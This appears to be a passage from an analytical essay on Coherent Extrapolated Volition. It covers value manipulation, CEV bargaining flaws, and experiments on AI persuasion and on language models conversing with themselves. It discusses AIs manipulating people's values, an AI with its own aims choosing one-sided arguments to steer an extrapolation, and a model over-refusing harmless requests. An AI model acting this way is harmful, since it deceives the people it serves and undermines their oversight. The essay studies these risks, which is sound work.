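s(t) = s* + (s₀ − s*) × e^(−(a + r)t).

As before, let one in a thousand people without the creed adopt it each year. Suppose the propagandist converts 60% of people in advance. If 1% of believers give it up each year, 9% of people will hold it after 1,000 years, the same as if he had done nothing. If nobody gives it up, 85% will hold it, compared with 63% without his efforts. So his work has a lasting effect only if he teaches people something they won't reconsider.

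The Pólya urn is more favourable to him, because newcomers copy whoever they meet. If he moves a population of billions from an even split to 60% red, it will stay at almost exactly 60% red forever. Independent thinkers could undo this, but it would take a long time if they are rare.

A propagandist who understood CEV would therefore try to change the kind of person Fred wants to be, rather than tell him lies that the AI could correct. The extrapolation would then move Fred further in that direction. He would need to do this before the AI modelled Fred, and would do best with people who are still forming their ideals, such as children.

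AI could make this kind of manipulation much easier. In 2018 Dai described a world with many AIs serving different owners, who would have a strong incentive to use them to change other people's values. He thinks attackers would have an advantage. An AI trying to convert Fred can easily check whether it has succeeded, so it can learn from practice. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems persuade people. An AI trying to protect Fred has no such test, because nobody knows a general way to distinguish manipulation from useful information. It could block all messages to Fred, including those from friends, who might be repeating what another AI had told them, but then he would also miss the conversations he needs to improve his values.

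Dai thinks this would especially favour people with simple values. Someone who is sure that the universe exists for the glory of his god thinks he has nothing to learn, so he can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. Someone who is unsure about morality can't do this without giving up on finding the answer. By the time anyone ran CEV, the confident people might have converted many of the uncertain ones.

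Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why value manipulation deserved special attention, since competing AIs could do many other terrible things, such as starting an arms race. He would rather prevent the competition. Dai answered that AIs might learn to cooperate, perhaps by merging into one AI whose goals are a compromise between theirs. This could prevent an arms race, but the compromise would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand. If the side with simple values is better at manipulation, it will get better terms. CEV has the same weakness, because it treats everyone equally once it starts but works from whatever values they have by then.

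### Choosing the arguments

Once the extrapolation begins, the AI has more influence over the result than any propagandist. Yudkowsky wants the modelled people to consider all the arguments, but no real procedure can present every possible argument to everyone, and Marcello objected that even their order might matter. An AI could therefore change the outcome without lying, by choosing which arguments to present and in what order.

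It might do so unintentionally. Dai compares human values to image classifiers, programs that learn to recognise objects from many example pictures. A classifier may work very well on pictures like those examples and give almost random answers for very different ones. Someone can also fool it by changing a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, but enough that the classifier labels it a lorry. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

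Dai sees no reason to think human values are immune to such failures. People formed their values in a limited range of situations, and those values might give senseless answers when somebody suddenly has godlike power. There might also be moral arguments that are wrong but almost irresistible, and an AI could find one while sincerely trying to help. If it searches billions of possible futures for the one Fred likes best, it may choose one he likes only because his judgement fails there.

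Searching makes a great difference. Suppose that Fred is sensible, and that only one in a million bad arguments would convince him. If he hears 50 bad arguments at random, the chance that any of them convinces him is about 0.005%. But suppose an AI can test ten million on a model of him and show him whichever works best. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one would work is

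1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Fred's good record in ordinary arguments is therefore weak evidence of how he would do against an AI that searches for an argument that will fool him. In reality, the AI's arguments wouldn't be fully independent, because someone who sees through one may see through others like it. The AI would then need to test more of them, or might find none that worked.

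One reader asked Dai how someone's values could be mistaken, since there seems to be nothing to compare them with except those same values. The reader added that, if he had to choose between two completely alien situations, he would be indifferent rather than choose randomly. Dai replied that some values seem less arbitrary than others, and that we have more reason to trust values we learned in familiar situations, or can justify philosophically, than values that appeared because a cosmic ray hit our brain. Dai thinks random answers to alien questions are more like the values caused by the cosmic ray. A supporter of CEV should accept at least part of this, because CEV assumes that people's current judgments can be wrong.

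Shah made a different objection: people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly as well as react. He expects our quick moral intuitions to be terrible in unfamiliar situations, but a person who stops to think should often notice that something is strange.

Dai agreed that this helps, because the confusion we feel when our intuitions and our reasoning disagree can warn us. But both may be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true and looks only for reasons to believe it. We may also feel so sure of one that we ignore the other. Even if we notice our confusion, it isn't clear what to do about it. Dai thinks these defences often work against other people, though he counts Nazism and cults among the cases where they failed. He doubts they would work against an AI that was much better at finding our weaknesses.

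Shah largely accepted that some arguments are persuasive but wrong. He still thought people compare well with classifiers, because explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those we evolved in, whereas classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on.

CEV would give people plenty of time to think and let them discuss their ideas with others who wished them well, which are some of the conditions in which Dai is most optimistic about reasoning. He thought people might eventually reach the right judgements this way, though perhaps only the few who are especially good at explicit reasoning. Having billions of people check each other's reasoning might help too, but only if they make different mistakes. Shah mentioned that an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others with a different design, so combining several classifiers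 mostly doesn't help. We don't know whether an argument made to fool one person would often fool others too.

An AI with its own aims would be more dangerous, because it would choose the arguments deliberately. It might, for example, use the evolutionary debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss, and give everyone a long, accurate account of how compassion evolved but never mention that selfishness evolved too. Choosing arguments at random would make this harder, but someone would still have to decide which arguments to choose from.

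Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that programmers who look at the details of the extrapolation might come across things that directly hack their minds. A slogan that won over the modelled population might also win over a programmer who reads it.

### People who know they are in an extrapolation

The modelled people might also try to influence the outcome. If they know everything the AI knows, they know that it is extrapolating them and how it will use the result. They could then state whichever preferences would have the best effect, whether or not they hold them.

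Yudkowsky discusses one version of this problem on Arbital. He worries that most of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation, so he considers letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. Suppose 90% of the extrapolated population would like to own artificial people as slaves. If they don't know about this check, they will ask for slavery, and the contributors will presumably reject it. If they do know, they may ask for the cruellest arrangement the contributors would tolerate.

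The vote could also give the contributors too much power. It is meant only to stop disasters, but people who feared rejection might adjust all their wishes to please the contributors. This small group would then influence every detail of the future, even though it could only vote yes or no.

If a modelled person is concerned about the coming check, Yudkowsky would have the AI extrapolate them as if they weren't. He explains this using updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory chooses the policy that will work best across all the situations it might be in, including ones where someone is only predicting what it would do. If the predictor acts on the prediction, the agent's predicted behaviour can affect the real world. Modelled people who reasoned like this could therefore change the real future by giving answers designed to pass the check.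 Yudkowsky would also stop the contributors from considering whether rejecting the result might get them something better, so that they judge only whether it is too horrible to allow.

This seems necessary if there is to be a check, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the modelled people know more than we do. The AI would have to hide a true and important fact from them, and people that clever might work it out again. The AI would also have to tell tactical motives from moral ones. Suppose Fred gives up a cruel plan because he imagines how it would look to the people who built the AI. He may be afraid of their veto, in which case deleting the thought would be right. But he may be seeing the plan from someone else's point of view for the first time, and then deleting the thought would undo some moral progress.

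Deletion also can't help with tactics that people adopt before the extrapolation. Yudkowsky gives more weight to strong wishes, so a man who knows that CEV is coming might spend years working himself into a rage about some issue. The rage would be genuine by the time the AI models him, so the AI would have no tactical thought to delete.

### A small hostile group

Yudkowsky has a good reason for giving strong wishes more weight. On Arbital, he says that vegans shouldn't have to take control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But the bargaining procedure he suggested for this turned out to give enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

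The procedure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009), which is about how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. He imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote. For example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction. A majority would normally have no reason to make such concessions, so the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. The parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know that.

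Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and argue that it discourages extreme options. Everyone has a reason to bargain with even a small minority, because otherwise the minority's favourite option might win the lottery. Newberry and Ord distinguish this from Random Dictator, a rule that does what one randomly chosen voter wants, because their delegates can agree on a compromise before they vote.

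Thomas Cederborg showed how badly this could go in CEV, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If the other 99% got their way, the future would be worth +1 to them, compared with 0 for nothing happening. Hell would be worth −100. If the AI picked a dictator at random, the expected value to the 99% would be

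0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than 0, so they would gain by letting the hostile 1% use all the resources in the universe however it liked, in return for a promise not to hurt anyone.

More generally, if hell is h times as bad as the good future is good, this happens whenever the hostile share of the population is greater than 1/(1 + h).

| How bad hell is (h) | Hostile share needed | People out of eight billion |
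|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1% | 79 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 8 |

The outcome can also be much worse than losing everything. Suppose that 1% of people are hostile and the worst thing they could do is worth −1,000,000 to everyone else. The random dictator is worth about −9,999 to everyone else, so they would rather accept a guaranteed punishment of −9,000, which is 90 times as bad as the hell in the first example. Cederborg describes religious fanatics who want to punish heretics as much as possible but would settle for a lesser punishment. For each heretic, the lesser punishment might be for the AI to create 10^15 minds that the heretic cares about and torture them for 10^15 years. The heretics' delegates would vote for this as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

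The bargain works only if the fanatics want it too. A man who wanted exactly the opposite of what everyone else wanted would have no reason to bargain, since any deal that was better for them would be worse for him. His delegates would vote for the worst possible hell and lose, because the parliament actually chooses the most popular option. The danger therefore comes from hostile people who would prefer a certain, smaller punishment to a small chance of the largest one. The other delegates accept the smaller punishment because they wrongly believe a lottery will decide the result.

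Telling the delegates the truth would remove this fear, but the majority would then have no reason to bargain with anyone, including the vegans. Cederborg points out that without the lottery, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Requiring more or less agreement has a similar problem. One LessWrong commenter observed that if CEV requires too much agreement, a few people who think death is good for us could stop it from making anyone immortal, and if it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% for fun.

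It may also be impossible to keep the delegates ignorant. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would notice the deception, but say we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion, thought any choice about what the delegates know would create a dilemma. In CEV the delegates represent people who are supposed to know everything the AI knows, so the AI would have to hide both the voting rule and the check from them.

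Forbidding threats wouldn't solve the problem. According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the model's designers wanted to rule out blackmail but hadn't fully specified how. A blackmailer threatens to do something he wouldn't otherwise want to do, whereas Cederborg's fanatics really want to punish heretics, so their delegates are only representing them honestly. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg argues that such people aren't far-fetched, because the idea that heretics deserve eternal torture has recurred throughout history.

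A defender of CEV could reply that extrapolation would change many of these people, such as those who want to punish heretics only because they believe God demands it. Cederborg sets this aside by assuming that the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly and that some fanatics remain. Extrapolation would probably leave far fewer fanatics, but if hell is bad enough, it takes very few. Someone could also create them on purpose. Dr. Evil would no longer need a trillion copies, because 81 million hostile ones would be 1% of the population. If hell were a million times as bad as the good future is good, about 8,000 would be enough.

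Yudkowsky conceded the point in his 2023 note on Arbital, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He also wrote that anyone who can't be relied on to notice such a problem and "scream about it", possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The arithmetic is simple, but the flaw went unnoticed for about seven years after his proposal became public in 2016.

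The concession is about the bargaining rule, but Cederborg thinks the problem is deeper. He argues that in any AI that does what a group wants, billions of other people decide which wishes about a particular person the AI will adopt, and that person has almost no influence over the decision. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, his 2025 follow-up, extends this criticism to several other proposals. He would give each person a say over the wishes that concern them. But the arithmetic doesn't apply to every bargaining rule. If the AI did nothing whenever negotiations failed, everyone else would get 0 without a deal instead of −0.01, and they would have no reason to give the fanatics anything in return for being left alone. The fanatics might still be able to block any agreement that left heretics unpunished.

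## What do experiments on people and AI systems show?

Nobody has run CEV, and no experiment can include people who know everything an AI knows. But researchers can test some of CEV's assumptions on ordinary people and on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. CEV assumes that good arguments will tend to persuade people, so experiments on persuasion test whether people find true claims more convincing than false ones. Experiments on group discussion test whether people agree more after talking to each other. Other researchers have left language models to talk among themselves to see how far views can move when nobody adds new information. Others have simulated people who learn from an AI that has learned from them, to test whether a population that comes to agree has found the truth.

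### Persuasion and truth

Wei Dai feared that an AI might find arguments that are wrong but almost irresistible. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to measure how persuasive current systems are. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

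The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare, and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than that. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

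Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness.

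Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-checker on the messages and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). However, the researchers didn't randomly assign true and false claims, so they can't be sure that a false claim would have worked as well in place of a true one. Each participant also heard only one side.

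CEV would remove part of this problem, because false claims wouldn't fool people who already knew the facts. Greater knowledge also helped a little in the experiment, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But unless people knew everything, an AI could still mislead them by choosing which true facts they considered.

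The effects also faded. When 2,782 participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

This is reassuring about a single conversation, but the modelled people in CEV would have many. If the remaining 1.9 points were permanent and the effects of separate conversations added up, the lasting shift from seven conversations would be about as large as the immediate shift from one. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question.

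Opinions about policy may also be easier to change than moral convictions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoned argument without emotional appeal often fails to change people's moral positions, because intuition and feeling strongly influence those positions. If this also holds for the modelled people, it would protect them from clever bad arguments but make good arguments less useful to them.

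### Talking it over

Yudkowsky wants the extrapolated people to have grown up together, partly because he thinks people make each other kinder. Experiments on group discussion suggest the effect depends on who is in the group.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). Small groups from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Members of the same group also came to agree more, even when they gave their opinions anonymously.

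James Fishkin and colleagues found the opposite in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). They held a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in mixed groups with a moderator, and questioned experts. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less.

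The two studies differ in many ways, including size, but the mix of people is probably an important reason for their different results. CEV's designers therefore face an awkward choice. If the AI models people's real social lives, people in Boulder will talk mostly to others who agree with them, and the extrapolation may move the two cities' views further apart. If it puts everyone in mixed groups with a moderator, they will probably agree more, but partly because the programmers chose that arrangement.

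More agreement isn't always better. A weekend of balanced discussion in 1750 might have persuaded slaveholders and abolitionists to compromise on treating slaves less harshly. The Boulder groups may have been right to become more worried about global warming.

An AI can also help people find a position they share. For *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model as a mediator. Members of a small group in Britain each wrote their opinion, and the AI drafted a joint statement, then revised it in response to their criticism. The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's about 56% of the time. Their views often moved closer together, and the successful statements included points from dissenters.

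Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to what CEV is meant to do with people's views. But the mediator chose among drafts by predicting which ones the group would like, and it didn't check facts, so a group that shared a prejudice could have received a well-written statement of it.

The rules of a discussion also affect the verdicts language models reach. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports more than 30,000 debates in which three models discussed everyday moral dilemmas. GPT-4.1 was the least likely to change its verdict when all the models answered at the same time, but the most likely to go along with the others when they took turns. In that case, its verdict depended strongly on who had spoken first. As the models came to agree, they also began to appeal to the same values. But a different speaking order could have produced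 another verdict, so their agreement may not mean that they had found a shared principle.

### Passing a text along a chain

A small bias that is hard to notice in one reply can have a large effect after many. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using a version of the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. A language model received a human-written text, followed an instruction and passed the result to another copy of itself, and so on for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts, six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

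They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Chains that began with very different texts often ended with similar ones, and toxicity soon fell almost to zero. The convergence was strongest when the instruction gave the model the most freedom. The first step did not reliably predict later ones. In one comparison, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

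To estimate where a chain was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain brings the value closer to I/(1 − s), whatever it was at the start. For example, suppose positivity runs from 0 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, so the value approaches 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at 0 will be at 0.4 after one chain and 0.48 after two. A cheerful text that starts at 1 will be at 0.6 and then 0.52.

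This makes Armstrong's suggestion of counting an extrapolation's end points more precise. If s were close to zero for a simulated moral discussion, people's original views would hardly affect the outcome. But a straight line has only one end point, so it can hide important differences. With the Llama models, for example, the positivity of the texts gathered around two separate values.

These were changes in the style of texts, and the models had no reason to defend what the texts said, whereas people who pass on a moral view often have a reason to defend it. But the finding about freedom is relevant to CEV, because "were more the people we wished we were" is a much looser instruction than "rephrase this without changing its meaning".

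### Models in conversation with themselves

In its 2025 report on the safety and behaviour of Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic said that two copies of the model tended to end up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" state when left to talk with no task. According to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of these conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols with hardly any words. They mention Scott Alexander's possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, but say the phenomenon is still poorly understood.

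In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tried this with seven models from several companies, in 60-message conversations. Four models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, reached the blissful state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there, while the other three mostly didn't.

Six of the models also answered questionnaires about the world, both with and without a prior conversation. After talking to themselves, the models were more likely to say that morality and truth are relative and that nature is conscious, and less likely to explain the world mechanically. The instructions that started the conversations explain some of the change, but the conversations changed more answers than the instructions alone did.

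The models had received no new evidence about these questions. Under Yudkowsky's test, the change would count as progress only if they had found good arguments while they talked, and an exchange of symbols is unlikely to contain many. But the models' views may not have changed in any deep sense. The whole conversation was still in their input when they answered the questionnaire, so their answers may just have continued its mood. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the worldview questionnaire after only one conversation per model, and they say it is not yet known whether the answers reflect anything inside the models that guides their behaviour elsewhere.

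After the conversations, every model that had room to improve gave safe answers to dangerous requests more often than before, although Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests. The spiritual themes may not have caused the improvement, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer.

The main topic of these conversations depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, describes 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (46%), and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (50%).

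Ko and Geiping found a similar pattern in debates about 20 controversial topics. When two copies of a model debated each other for 20 turns, their replies came to resemble text typical of that model, whether the copies defended opposing sides or just discussed the topic. Where Ko and Geiping repeated the debates, the replies ended up similar to those in the earlier runs. When different models debated, some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku's partners moved towards its style, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. These results are based on how similar the texts were, so they partly reflect style rather than opinion.

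This suggests that agreement between two runs of the extrapolation may not show that humanity would reliably want the same thing. The runs might agree because the same AI modelled humanity both times, and everyone it models gradually starts to think like the AI.

Other experiments suggest that a language model can play a person fairly consistently and still misrepresent a population. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which models played people with assigned values. The researchers compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history. By their strict standard, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, the model that drifted most. But the societies as a whole put more emphasis on survival, meaning physical and economic security, than the researchers had intended. An AI that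 checked only for drift could miss an error like this.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) had less reassuring results. It tested a model that was instructed once, either to strongly express a value such as benevolence or to express its opposite, and was then asked 100 questions. The effect of the instruction gradually faded, and the answers became more neutral. Similarly, a model told to act as Fred might gradually stop answering as he would, even though nothing had changed his mind.

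### Does reflection make moral views more reliable?

Marcello's objection to CEV was that people might reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found a similar effect when it asked models to choose between moral principles in short stories. In 26 of 30 sets of stories, giving a model the same choices in reverse order changed how it ranked the principles or produced choices that fit no consistent ranking. In one set, reversing the order moved the principle Grok had ranked highest to second from last. People show similar reversals in experiments on moral choice.

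More reflection might help. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a model that revises its judgements until they fit together can become more accurate and truthful. This makes sense for factual questions, because a model's false judgements tend to conflict with its correct ones.

It is less clear that this works for moral questions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments it had scored itself. After training, reversing the order of two options in a difficult dilemma changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But the model did not become more independent. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%), and when the researchers had each side of a dispute tell the story, it sided with both narrators in 44% of cases, about as often as before.

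An AI that looked only at consistency would rate this as an improvement. It would probably also rate the loyalty creed highly, because the creed's followers could apply it the same way every time.

A model's reflections may also be a poor guide to human moral growth. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that training may teach language models to sound like people with mature moral views, without the development that produces such views in people. It calls this "moral ventriloquism". Some of the models gave sophisticated moral reasons that didn't match their choices. If we asked such a model what Fred would think after 50 more years of growing up, its answer might sound wise but tell us little about what Fred would actually think.

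### Learning from an AI that learns from you

In CEV, the AI would teach the modelled people and predict what they come to think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies when a similar feedback loop between chatbots and their users could make a population permanently confident in something false.

In their mathematical model, each person keeps measuring an unknown quantity, with random errors, and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines the estimates and announces the result. Everyone treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own estimates. They become more confident and report back to the AI, which becomes more confident too.

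If there are N − 1 people, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's, then each round trip multiplies the old evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the repetition and everyone finds the truth. If it is more than 1, they never do.

Suppose there are 100 people. If both weights are 0.05, each round trip multiplies the influence of the old evidence by 0.25, and all the later repetitions together add only a third to its original influence. If both weights are 0.2, each round trip multiplies it by 4. After five trips, the repetition counts for 1,024 times as much as the original evidence, and any error in those early measurements is very hard to correct.

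With eight billion people, even tiny weights would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually trust each opinion less when there are more opinions, so we can't simply put a larger population into the formula.

They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano, using opinions from an internet forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an apparent expert that only summarised their own opinions. On every topic, their opinions converged near one of the two extremes. We should expect people to converge if they are told to trust the same authority and never learn new facts. It is more surprising that they became extreme, because a simple average of their opinions would often have been near the middle.

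The evidence from real users is weaker. In a collection of more than 800,000 chatbot conversations, the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages became less varied over time among users of GPT-4, but more varied among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. But when the researchers followed individual heavy users, the decline was statistically significant on only two of six measures. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

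### How idealised people might differ

The loop in the mathematical model depends on a factual mistake, since people don't realise that the AI is repeating their own opinions. Idealised people would know this and could stop counting the same evidence twice. They should also notice false claims much better than Hackenburg's participants did. But they would need something else to correct their moral views. People in the model eventually find the truth because they keep measuring it, and nobody knows whether moral reflection includes anything like a measurement.

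More knowledge wouldn't remove the effects of how a discussion is organised. However wise the modelled people are, someone still has to decide whether people from Boulder talk to people from Colorado Springs, who speaks first, and who writes the summary. Wise people might make better allowances for these choices, but studies of volunteers who talked for a weekend can't show how much of the effect would remain after centuries of discussion.

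The experiments on language models are weaker evidence about people, who get bored, end conversations and argue with others. No human friendship is known to have ended the way some of the models' conversations did, in an exchange of spiral symbols. But the experiments would be directly relevant if the AI used something like a language model to predict what people would come to want. The model's habits could then affect the extrapolation even if no real person shares them, and a small habit could grow over many more than 60 messages.

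## How would anyone notice that the extrapolation had gone wrong?

Programmers would need CEV because nobody knows what humanity would want after centuries of reflection, so they couldn't check the AI's result against a known answer. They also couldn't rely on the AI to warn them, because an AI that had extrapolated humanity's wishes badly would take the bad result as its goal. They would have to look for indirect signs of error before letting it act.

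### Questions with known answers

Programmers could test some of the extrapolation methods directly. Before the AI predicts what Fred would think after growing up for another fifty years, it could predict what he will think next week after reading a particular book, and someone could then ask him. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should have, points out that "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose accuracy and competence, which people can check against the outside world today. They can't check CEV's output in the same way.

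Yudkowsky expected some prediction failures to show up early. If human moral judgement depended on a special power of carbon atoms that no silicon chip could match, the AI would find that it couldn't predict people's moral judgements, and the attempt would fail before doing any harm. This seems right for an AI that predicts badly from the start, but an AI could predict next week's opinions very well and still have a slight bias that matters only over fifty years.

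A few of the long-range answers are also fairly certain. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says that if an algorithm found no coherent sense in which people want to avoid death by paperclip machine, its programmers should suspect that they had chosen a silly way to work out what people want. This check would expose a gross error, but a population that had adopted the loyalty creed would pass it, because its members don't want to become paperclips either. To add harder questions, the programmers would have to decide the answers in advance, and they could decide wrongly. In 1750, they might have expected any sound extrapolation to protect the right to own slaves.

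### Spread and muddle

The AI's own uncertainty is another possible warning. Yudkowsky thinks the AI might be able to act if it were 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something. If the range ran from 20% to 80%, the AI should leave the question open, and if nearly every question were that uncertain, it should stop altogether. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the sense CEV requires, and he forbids programmers to force a confident answer out of a procedure that hasn't found one.

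Many accidents of history would show up as high spread, provided that the AI imagined enough alternative histories. If people demanded that outsiders suffer and were then appalled when it happened, that would show up as high muddle.

Neither measure would reveal the loyalty creed. It produces very little spread because almost the same share of people adopt it in every run. Muddle might even fall as more people adopted the creed, because people like Fred, who used to feel torn between helping friends and helping strangers, would no longer feel that conflict.

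Programmers might learn more by watching for sudden changes. If the modelled people had argued about outsiders for 300 years and then nearly all agreed within ten, the cause might have been the creed or a very good argument. Someone would still have to look at what people had said to each other and judge which it was.

### Distance

Yudkowsky describes some wishes as being at a medium distance, meaning that Fred would need a long education before they seemed obvious in retrospect. They fall between wishes he would accept as soon as someone explained them and wishes he couldn't understand at all. A long distance is a reason for caution, because people today can't check the result, but it is a poor sign of corruption. A slaveholder in 1750 might have needed years of argument to see why slavery was wrong, but he might have accepted the loyalty creed after an evening with persuasive friends.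 An alarm that went off at a medium distance would therefore have stopped abolition but missed the creed.

Yudkowsky would also let people's medium-distance selves decide whether to trust their long-distance selves. He could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition if there were a comprehensible reason to do so. We do something similar when we let a doctor we trust choose a specialist whose work we couldn't follow. This check works only if the medium-distance selves are still sound.

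Distance also depends on how firm the steps were, which may be the most useful part of the measure for finding corruption. An inspector could ask whether Fred changed his mind because he learned something or because his friends threatened to shun him. But only the AI could inspect centuries of conversations among billions of people. It would probably apply the same idea of a good reason that it had used in the extrapolation, so it would miss any error in that idea.

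### Running the extrapolation again

Repeated runs are better at exposing accidents. The AI could vary the order in which people hear arguments, their moods, and whom they meet. Suppose that chance leads humanity to one view in 70% of runs and to a rival view in the other 30%. The probability that ten independent runs all agree is

0.7^10 + 0.3^10 ≈ 3%,

so ten runs would almost certainly expose the problem.

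The AI could also divide the modelled people into, say, 100 groups that never meet. If most people would eventually work out an idea for themselves, it should appear in nearly every group. If the idea spreads mainly by contact, it may appear only in groups where someone happened to invent it. This could expose a version of the loyalty creed that few people would think of alone. But a brilliant argument against slavery might also occur to only one person in a billion, so the AI couldn't discard every idea missing from most groups.

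Repetition can't expose a fault that all the runs share, and unanimity can even be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for ordinary British pots and 30% of the time for ordinary Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from makers who added a lot of the element to their clay. For these pots, the test is positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

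The chance that the pot is British is about 95% after five positive tests in a row, 90% after ten, and only 62% after twenty. Fewer than one in a thousand ordinary British pots would pass twenty tests in a row, so this pot probably came from one of the unusual makers. In that case, the tests are no evidence of where it came from.

The same arithmetic applies if we replace the tests with runs of CEV. Suppose that each run normally gets a hard moral question right 70% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that something in the design pushes 90% of runs towards the same answer, right or wrong. Twenty unanimous runs would then be less reassuring than five. They would show that the runs had probably stopped providing evidence about the answer, not that the answer was wrong. If the shared fault usually favoured bad answers, as an idea that spreads well but harms people might, unanimity would be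 evidence against the answer.

Gunn and colleagues found an old legal rule that fits this reasoning. In classical Jewish law, a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin unanimously condemned him to death. An ordinary capital case had 23 judges. In Gunn and colleagues' model of eyewitness identification, 23 unanimous witnesses would make guilt hardly more likely than chance.

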